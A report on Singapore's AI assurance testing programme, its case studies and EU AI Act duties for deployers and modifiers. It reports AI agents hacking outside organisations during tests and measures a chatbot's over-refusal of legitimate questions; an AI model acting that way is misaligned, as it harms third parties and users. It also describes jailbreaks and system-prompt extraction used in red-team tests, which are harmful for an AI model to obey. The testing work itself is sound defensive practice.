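IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms for taking part. The application must normally use a language or multimodal model, and the deployer must have put it into use or intend to. The tester examines the whole application, not just the language model. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the testing company Resaro, supports this rule. Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts in different systems, depending on the subject and the prompt's structure.

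Each application must also add something to what the organisers already know. Their examples from July 2025 include agents, leaks of private data and industries that the programme had not yet covered. They might therefore reject an ordinary bank chatbot. The bank would have a stronger case if it proposed comparing its fine-tuned model with the original open model in the tests.

Once the organisers accept an application, they introduce the deployer to testers who suit its aims. According to AI Verify Foundation, the deployer then chooses one and negotiates the terms. The pair has three months to finish the work and write it up. IMDA charges nothing for the introduction, but the tester may charge for the test. In 2025 the organisers were arranging to pay part of the tester's fee, giving preference to tests done in Singapore.

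The results stay between the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share the results and the regulator agrees. Regulators may observe a test, but a participant can keep them out. This makes it easier for a bank to volunteer, because a bad result won't automatically reach its supervisor, but the supervisor may never hear of a serious fault.

In return, the pair publishes a case study in a set format. The format covers the application's design, the foundation model, any fine-tuning, the risks, the test methods, the pass marks and the staff time, but not the test results.

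### What the Starter Kit asks for

The Starter Kit, which IMDA built partly on lessons from the programme's 2025 pilot, is now the baseline guidance for participants. They don't have to follow it, but the organisers ask them to explain which parts they found irrelevant.

The kit has three steps. The deployer identifies the relevant risks and sets pass marks, runs the tests, and then decides whether the results are good enough for release. IMDA lists five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to override safeguards. The organisers' 2025 slides listed all of these except biased decisions.

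For each risk, the tester starts with output testing, which treats the application as a black box and checks what it produces. The tester then uses component testing to look inside the application for the cause of any failure.

IMDA also recommends some ready-made benchmarks, but none for biased decisions or data leaks, because those risks depend too much on the application. Several benchmarks for local needs, including one on Singapore law, were still in development when version 1.0 came out in January 2026.

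### The 2025 pilot

Between February and May 2025, the pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore. Nine of the applications were fully in use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. The pilot therefore provides more evidence on checking systems already in use than on deciding whether to release them. Twelve of the 17 applications served the deployer's own staff, and twelve had a person checking the output.

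Inaccuracy was the most common concern, in 15 applications. Breaches of industry rules and unsafe content came next, with nine each. The deployers didn't have time to test every risk they considered important. What the testers measured depended heavily on the application, as these examples from AI Verify Foundation show:

| Application | Concern | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's screening of job candidates | unfair bias | impact ratios by sex and race |
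| Changi Airport's passenger chatbot | refusing legitimate questions | share of refusals that it should have answered |
| Standard Chartered's drafts of client emails | inconsistency | similarity of drafts written from the same inputs |
| Unique's investment research assistant | irrelevant search results | mean reciprocal rank, among others |

An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a screening tool passes 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top of the search results the right passage appears:

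$$\text{MRR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the first right passage for question $i$. If it comes first for two questions and fourth for a third, the score is $(1+1+\tfrac14)/3=0.75$. A low score tells the bank to repair the search before it spends anything on retraining the model.

Few deployers had suitable test data. Some testers used old records, and others invented cases. To test an anti-money-laundering assistant built by Tookitaki, Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic into 100 ordinary queries. Software can make thousands of such changes, but someone who knows the business has to decide which are realistic and what a good answer to each altered query would be.

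This is part of what the organisers meant when they concluded, as The Straits Times reported, that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Participants in the pilot who used automated judges still had experts check the judges. The conclusion rests on the participants' experience, and nobody ran the same test with and without experts to compare how many faults each version found.

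Changi General Hospital's test shows how scarce that expertise can be. The hospital had built an application that summarises medical reports, and worried most that the application would extract a wrong fact or recommend the wrong follow-up. The consultancy SoftServe tested it on historical data. The case study from AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that it was difficult to get busy specialists to test each small improvement. It suggests having the application cite the source text for every fact, so that doctors can review summaries faster, and sending summaries with low confidence scores to a person. The second suggestion works only if wrong summaries tend to get low scores, which a hospital can check by having doctors read some of the high-scoring ones.

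### From 17 applications to 30

The programme became permanent in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Three testing firms, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, handled eight of the 13 newer cases.

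Changi General Hospital, the software company Fourtitude and the technology company NCS each returned with a second application. They presumably found the first test worth the effort, though they may also have valued the publicity.

The hospital's second application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and drug doses, is riskier than its first. Guardrails AI tested it. AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. A wrong dose or an inappropriate reply to a distressed child could do serious harm, yet the programme doesn't require either deployer to publish how often its chatbot failed.

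### A Thai bank's staff assistant

KASIKORN Business Technology Group (KBTG), the technology arm of one of Thailand's largest banks, submitted an assistant called Jingjai. It answers employees' questions about insurance and financial benefits, and should give facts without making recommendations. Employees write to it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai spelled in Roman letters.

AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes how the security company Vulcan attacked the system of the same name. Vulcan chose 11 threats, such as leaking the system prompt or giving investment advice, and 29 attack techniques. Combining every threat with every technique in four language formats gave $11\times29\times4=1{,}276$ cases, or 319 per format. A model generated the cases, Vulcan's experts reviewed them, and native speakers wrote the prompts in Romanised Thai. Vulcan also ran identical attacks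 in separate sessions.

KBTG had expected a routine check, an IMDA manager told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026). One Thai prompt asked Jingjai to act as a fortune-cookie writer and include the best Thai shares to buy. Jingjai named specific shares, which a regulator could treat as investment advice. Another prompt, in Romanised Thai, led Jingjai to begin describing how it retrieves information, which could help an attacker plan the next attempt.

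Jingjai did well on widely known sensitive subjects, including insults to the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia. It did worse on local prejudice, producing content that discriminated against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok. A bank that tested only sensitive subjects taken from the news would have missed this.

Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. Without the rates, it is hard to know whether the gap reflects a real difference between the languages. Suppose 20 attacks worked only in Thai and 14 only in English. By the coin-toss calculation used earlier to compare two models, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time even if the languages were equally safe.

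Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but mostly because Jingjai didn't fully understand them. Vulcan had checked beforehand that the assistant had a basic grasp of all four formats, but the check was evidently too easy. A better one would use harmless questions as long and convoluted as the attacks. If the assistant can't answer those, its failure to comply with the attacks isn't evidence that it's safe.

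A team of fewer than three people at Vulcan spent about two weeks on the work, and two people at KBTG spent about four weeks. KBTG supplied no data and didn't review the test cases. That kept the test independent, but KBTG's staff would have known which wrong answers about insurance could cost an employee the most. The case study recommends stronger controls and closer monitoring of risky answers, but doesn't describe any fixes or retesting.

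### A simulated patient that got worse as it got safer

The medical school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore did fix its voicebot and have it tested again. The voicebot plays a patient so that students can practise asking about symptoms and showing empathy. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes the tests by Knovel Engineering.

The testers made false suggestions, for example that the patient took vitamin supplements, to see whether the voicebot would go along with them. They listened for details that changed during a conversation, such as the number of years since the patient gave up smoking. They also announced that the simulation was over, or posed as quality-assurance staff who needed to see the system prompt. To measure consistency, they asked the same 29 clinical questions in three sessions, speaking warmly in one, neutrally in another and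 curtly in the third. They ran this comparison in English and Chinese.

The speaker's tone made no difference to the answers. A chatbot that gives out opening hours can ignore tone, but a student who snaps at a simulated patient and gets the same answers as a kind student learns the wrong lesson. The cause may lie outside the language model. If the software first turns speech into text, the tone is lost before the model receives the input, and more fine-tuning on text wouldn't restore it.

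After the school's changes, the voicebot resisted manipulative prompts better, but its handling of English and Chinese became unstable. The testers had been logging transcriptions to catch the system wrongly switching between the two languages. If they had retested only the prompts that failed the first time, they would have seen only the improvement. The published account gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge whether the improvement outweighed the new instability.

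Knovel spent 30 days testing the voicebot by voice because people had to work through many combinations by hand. The school needed only about a week to discuss the tests and improve the voicebot.

### A legal research tool and the missing model names

The Singapore Academy of Law submitted LawNet AI, which answers lawyers' questions from a collection of cases and legislation. It resembles the systems this reference covers because it uses an adapted model. LawNet's *Introducing* describes the search tool, then in beta, as running on a model from IMDA, fine-tuned for contract law and combined with retrieval. But the tool would attempt questions on any subject. IMDA both helped to run the testing programme and supplied the model behind one of the products in it, which is a good reason to want an outside tester.

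*Grounding Legal Research*, by the testing company Resaro, describes tests of whether the tool's answers were correct, complete and supported by their sources, and whether the tool would reveal its system prompt. Resaro also repeated questions word for word, then with typing errors, synonyms, filler words and a different tone, because the answer should stay the same if the question's meaning hasn't changed.

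That last test is difficult in law because a small change in wording can change the right answer. "Can a tenant end the lease?" and "Can a tenant end the lease early?" look like paraphrases, but a tool could answer them differently and be right both times. An automated judge that checks for identical answers would report a fault. Resaro concluded that each test question needs enough context to have one clear answer. It also warned that general-purpose test data can omit newer decisions that have replaced older ones. Resaro's summary describes these lessons but gives no scores.

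None of these accounts shows whether open-weight models did better or worse than closed ones. KBTG's case study mentions only "advanced language model technology", and the university's describes the voicebot's cloud hosting in detail without naming its language model. LawNet's description shows that its model was fine-tuned, but not whether the starting model had open weights. The programme's format includes a request for details of the foundation model and any fine-tuning. If the organisers required the model's name and version, a deployer could at least find the cases closest to its own.

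### Whether the programme makes applications safer

Outside testers found faults that the deployers wanted to know about, but the programme has published no evidence that tested applications cause less harm.

The participants volunteered, and companies that volunteer for a test are probably more careful than those that don't. If their applications later had fewer failures, that care might be the reason, rather than the testing. The case studies don't show whether testing helped, because they leave out the results needed for a before-and-after comparison. The people who write them also have a commercial interest. The organisers openly offer testers a chance to meet customers and show what they can do, and deployers can advertise that they had an outside test.

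A fair comparison needs similar applications that didn't get a test. If more deployers applied than the testers could handle, the organisers could choose by lottery who went first and count serious failures in both groups over the next six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly

$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

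applications, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that fail without and with a test. If testing cut the share from 40% to 20%, $n$ would be about 80. With 13 new cases in the ten months to May 2026, the programme would need about five years to test that many.

The organisers could ask each pair to publish how many serious faults it found, how many the deployer fixed, and how many came back in the retest. Six months later, they could ask the deployer which failures the test had missed. This wouldn't prove that testing prevents harm, but it would be far more informative for a bank choosing a tester than the current case studies.

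### Accrediting the testers

A bank that looks for a tester outside the programme has little guidance on which firm to choose. The AI Verify Foundation has pointed out that there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026). On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit such firms.

Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will check a firm's technical skill against guidance such as the Starter Kit. They will also look at its track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers a stated range of tests, so the bank would need to check that a firm's accreditation includes, say, attacks in Vietnamese.

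The foundation's page still lists the third quarter of 2026 as the scheme's expected opening date and invites early expressions of interest, so the page doesn't show whether the scheme has started.

The scheme could help the bank avoid an incompetent tester, but it won't make testers independent of the clients who pay them. The foundation is also consulting the industry on what the assessment should cover. Testing firms know the work best, but they have an interest in criteria they already meet. Accrediting a tester also does not certify any application. The foundation warns that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, not later changes.

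### Regulatory sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union uses the same word for a scheme with more legal weight. In a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of its AI Act, a national authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system for a limited time. The two agree on a plan, and the authority advises the company on what the law requires. The sandbox's main purpose is to help companies with new products comply, and to show regulators how the rules work in practice.

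| | Singapore's programme | EU regulatory sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the deployer gets | an introduction to a specialist tester | supervision and legal guidance from an authority |
| Role of regulators | optional observers | supervisors who can halt the testing |
| Legal effect | none | some protection from fines, and a report that can help to show compliance |
| What becomes public | a case study without test results | the final report, if the company and the authority both agree |

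A company that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith won't face administrative fines for breaking the AI Act during the sandbox, but it remains liable for harm to other people. If a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a child's parent during a supervised trial, the family could still seek damages.

At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Officials who later check whether the system complies with the Act must take that report into account in the company's favour, which can speed up approval. This gives a company a stronger reason to take part than Singapore's programme offers, but also a reason to present its system favourably to the authority.

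An EU sandbox doesn't necessarily include an outside technical test. A hospital could spend months in one getting good advice on its legal duties and still need to hire a tester to check, for example, whether its chatbot can be made to recommend ten times the right dose of paracetamol.

The Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one sandbox running, alone or jointly with other states. EU lawmakers have since postponed some of the Act's deadlines, so a hospital should ask its national authority whether a sandbox is open and accepts systems like its own before including sandbox testing in its release plan.

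## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

At the end of testing, the bank has scores from its own engineers, a report from an outside tester and a list of unfixed faults. Every system has some faults, so the bank has to decide which ones it can accept. It should set the rules for that decision before it sees the results, as with the pass marks.

### Ranking the faults

The bank's pass marks cover the faults it expected. To rank the others, it can estimate how much harm each would do in a day:

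$$\text{daily harm} = N \times P(s)\times P(f\mid s)\times L,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $P(s)$ is the share in which the risky situation $s$ comes up, $P(f\mid s)$ is the chance that the assistant then fails, and $L$ is the average loss.

This estimate is too low for faults that somebody can exploit. If an odd phrase makes the assistant reveal a stranger's balance, hardly any ordinary customer will type it, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it all day. Some harms are also too serious to average. The bank therefore grades each fault and sets a rule for each grade:

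| Grade | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | a customer could lose their savings | blocks release, however rare |
| Serious | a wrong deadline for disputing a payment | blocks release if it affects more than 1 in 1,000 such questions |
| Minor | wrong opening hours for a branch | the bank fixes it within a month |

### A good average and a stolen card

Suppose the bank requires the assistant to pass 95% of 2,000 test cases and to have no known critical faults. The assistant passes 1,948 cases, or 97.4%. In 30 of the 52 failures, it gives the wrong opening hours. In another failure, a customer reports a stolen card, the simulated card system times out, and the assistant says the card is frozen when it isn't. The testers try ten variations of this case, and the assistant gives the same false confirmation in nine.

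A test set doesn't show how often a situation occurs in real life, so the product manager's figure of one failure in 2,000 doesn't measure how many customers the fault will affect. If 200 of the bank's 20,000 daily conversations are requests to freeze a stolen card, and the card system times out on 0.5% of them, the fault will affect about 0.9 customers a day, or 330 a year. At an average loss of £600, that is £540 a day. Wrong opening hours might affect 200 people a day and cost each of them £1 in lost time, or £200 a day in total. The opening-hours errors lower the average score thirty times as much as the stolen-card error, although they do less than half the damage. Under the bank's rules, the false confirmation blocks the release.

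The safest repair is to have ordinary software check the card's status and write the confirmation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the bank can rerun only the card tests, with some new variations, and a sample of the other tests. If the engineers fine-tuned the model instead, they would need to rerun every test.

Repeated testing can let an unfit version through by luck. If such a version has a 10% chance of passing each round, its chance of passing at least one of five rounds is $1-0.9^5\approx 41\%$. The bank should use some fresh cases in every round and record failed rounds.

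### The person who decides and the written record

One named person should approve or refuse the release. At the bank this could be the head of customer protection, who doesn't answer to the team that built the assistant. A committee can advise, but if eight people approve a release jointly, each can assume that somebody else has read the fraud results. The named person should be able to waive the rule on critical faults only with a written reason and the agreement of the bank's risk committee.

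The record of the decision identifies the exact version and lists the test results, the faults the bank has accepted and why it accepted them. It also lists what nobody tested, which is easy to leave out because there is no result to report. For the bank's assistant, the list might include telephone calls, conversations of more than 40 messages, and Somali. Each untested item should lead to a limit on the release, such as keeping the assistant off the telephone line, or to a test with a date and an owner.

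### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed, and it produces evidence that no test set can. The bank might start with its own staff, then move to 1% of conversations, then 10%, then half. By the rule of thumb used earlier for clean test results, $n$ conversations without a critical fault put the 95% upper limit on the fault rate at about $3/n$. The table assumes two clean weeks at each stage:

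| Share of conversations | Conversations in two weeks | Upper limit on the fault rate | Faults a day this would allow at full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,800 | 0.11% | 21 |
| 10% | 28,000 | 0.011% | 2 |
| 50% | 140,000 | 0.002% | 0.4 |

These limits hold only if somebody would have noticed every fault. If staff check one conversation in ten, the first stage yields only 280 checked conversations, which raises the limit to about 1%, or 214 faults a day. The bank should also choose the customers at random, since volunteers are probably more at ease with chatbots than other customers are.

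To investigate a fault, the bank needs to log each conversation, the passages the search found, the tool requests and their results, and the version that was running. These logs contain customers' private details, so the bank should restrict who can read them and delete them on a fixed schedule. Staff should read a random sample of conversations as well as the complaints, because a customer who got the wrong fee may never find out.

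The bank also needs a quick way back to the previous version. It should save the weights, prompt, filters and settings together, because nobody has tested the old model with a new prompt. The software library from Seth and colleagues includes a tool that stores each repaired model as a numbered version the deployer can restore, and releases a version only after it has met set safety thresholds. The fee pages are an exception, since restoring last month's pages would bring back last month's fees. Going back doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, so the bank also has to find and contact the customers the assistant misled.

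A bank that serves its assistant from its own computers can withdraw a bad version within minutes. It would lose that ability if it published the adapted weights.

Customers need a button in the chat for reporting a bad answer, branch staff need a number to call, and the outside researchers the bank has invited to test the assistant need an address. Someone has to read the reports at weekends and have the authority to switch off card freezes without waiting for a meeting. If a fault also appears in the starting model, the bank should tell the model's maker, because other deployers probably have the same fault.

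### Changes that call for new tests

A test result applies to one version in one use. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sorts changes that may alter a system's risks into four groups: changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the people who oversee it. A bank could turn these into rules for retesting:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New starting model, new training data or merged weights | everything |
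| Compression | everything, with results separated by language and by skill, such as arithmetic |
| New prompt | all critical cases and a sample of the rest, including harmless requests |
| New tool | everything the tool can do, in an isolated environment, and attacks that try to misuse it |
| New help pages | the search step, and questions that the old pages answered differently |
| New filter, or a new threshold for an old one | harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes |
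| New language or group of users | a new set of cases written by people who know that group |
| Less human checking | the faults that staff used to catch |

EU product guidance, which Schnurr summarises, doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This works well when a company replaces a help page but badly when it retrains a model's weights, because training on computer code can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests that have nothing to do with code.

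A system's risks can change even if nobody has modified it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system improves its ratings for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives ratings unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse. The hospital should therefore keep a list of which systems feed which, and retest the systems that depend on one that changes. It also makes sense to repeat a core set of tests every few months, since patients may start asking about new drugs.

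### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model could count as the provider of a new model, but the Act doesn't say when. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models.

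As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing effort. The modification has to take more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac13\, C_{\text{original}}.$$

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

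The bank's fine-tuning is far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the maker trained the bank's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is $2.4\times10^{23}$. The bank trains on 4,000 chats of about 1,000 tokens each, three times over, which takes about $5.8\times10^{17}$ operations. It would need about 400,000 times as many to reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it.

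A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and its copyright policy covers only that data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

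The amount of computation used to adapt a model is a poor guide to safety drift, which can be severe after a single round of LoRA training that uses little computation. A deployer can therefore badly weaken a model's safeguards without legally becoming its provider. The Commission chose this measure because it is easy to calculate and tends to correlate with capability. It is a reasonable way to decide who writes the documentation, but the bank can't use it to determine whether its assistant is safe.

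A deployer can also become the provider of a model without changing it. The guidelines treat a company as the model's provider if it builds the model into a product for the EU even though the model's maker, based outside the EU, has clearly ruled out its use there. The bank should check the licence for such an exclusion.

### The separate rule for high-risk systems

A system is the finished product built around a model, and the Act regulates some systems more strictly because of what they do. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and, according to the National Law Review, credit assessment. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The bank's assistant for questions about fees is probably not high-risk, but an assistant that assesses loan applicants would be. If the bank builds one from downloaded weights and puts it into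 service under its own name, the bank is its provider, however little it changed the model.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only wrote a prompt.

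A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. A bank that expects to retrain its lending assistant every year can avoid some of these new assessments by describing the retraining in the first one and setting limits on how far the results may shift. Schnurr points out that the rule leaves many cases unclear, such as whether lowering the cut-off for shortlisting candidates is a substantial modification. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

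Organisations that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties. Under Article 26 of the Act, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set new dates:

| Systems | Date |
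|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | only once their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if they were already in use |

Under the AI Act's exception for older systems, a bank that launches a lending assistant in November 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until it redesigns the assistant. This gives the bank a reason to put off a major repair. Other laws, including those on discrimination and compensation for harm, apply regardless of the Act's dates.

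### The Commission's inquiries and tests before release

In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources.

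The dispute is about whether the Act covers such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If the Commission's case succeeds, makers of the most advanced models will have to treat a test itself as a possible source of harm and show that they checked the environment before starting. If the case fails, the same hack could break the Act after a model's release but not before it.

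The inquiries concern makers of general-purpose models rather than the bank, but the bank's own tests depend on the exemption. A test on invented customers in a sealed environment fits the exemption well, although a trial with 1% of real customers may not. Schnurr says it is unsettled whether the exemption covers comparing versions on live users or giving selected business customers early previews. He warns that a strict reading would burden companies and a loose one would weaken the law. He raises the second risk even though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported the research series, would benefit from a loose reading.

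The bank should assume that the Act applies once customers rely on the assistant's answers. This changes little for an assistant that answers questions about fees. For a high-risk lending assistant, Article 60 provides a regulated way to run real-world tests. The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to Annex I products such as medical devices. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or lower-risk systems.

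### Whether duties should fall on the maker or the deployer

The best argument for putting the main duty on deployers is that nobody else can test the finished system. The maker of an open model doesn't know the bank exists and has never seen its chats, prompt or card system. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the drift, because the drift is in the fine-tuned checkpoint, not the released one. The Commission reasons similarly about very large modifications, saying the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk. A maker that had to answer for every adaptation might also stop publishing weights.

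The argument for placing a duty on makers is that they know more about the model and can do once what thousands of deployers would otherwise each do badly. Only the maker knows what was in the training data and which harmful requests the safety training covered, and a small hospital has little chance of finding a hidden backdoor. The maker can't predict how the bank's chats will change the model, but it has known since 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so drift in general is foreseeable. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard to determine who is accountable for a harm when an open model has passed through many hands, sometimes in several countries. A duty on the maker would at least give the injured person one organisation that is easy to identify.

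Most of this conflict disappears if each side is required to do the work only it can do. The deployer should test the finished system, because no maker's test can replace that. The maker should fine-tune its own model on several ordinary datasets before release and publish how far its refusal rate falls. Drift varies too much for those figures to predict the bank's result, but they would help the bank avoid a fragile model. If this testing cost the maker £50,000 and spared 1,000 deployers £5,000 each in failed attempts, it would save them £5 million in total.

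EU law already divides the work in roughly this way for high-risk systems, but it serves users of open models less well. Under Article 25, the original provider of a system must tell a new provider about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly said that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt from that rule, but general-purpose models are not, and it is hard to see how a maker could reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads its weights. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking either duty.

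For other uses, the makers of most open-source models don't have to give deployers documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A hospital can therefore be entitled to less information about a free model than about one it pays for. It should ask for the maker's list of known failures before it chooses a model.
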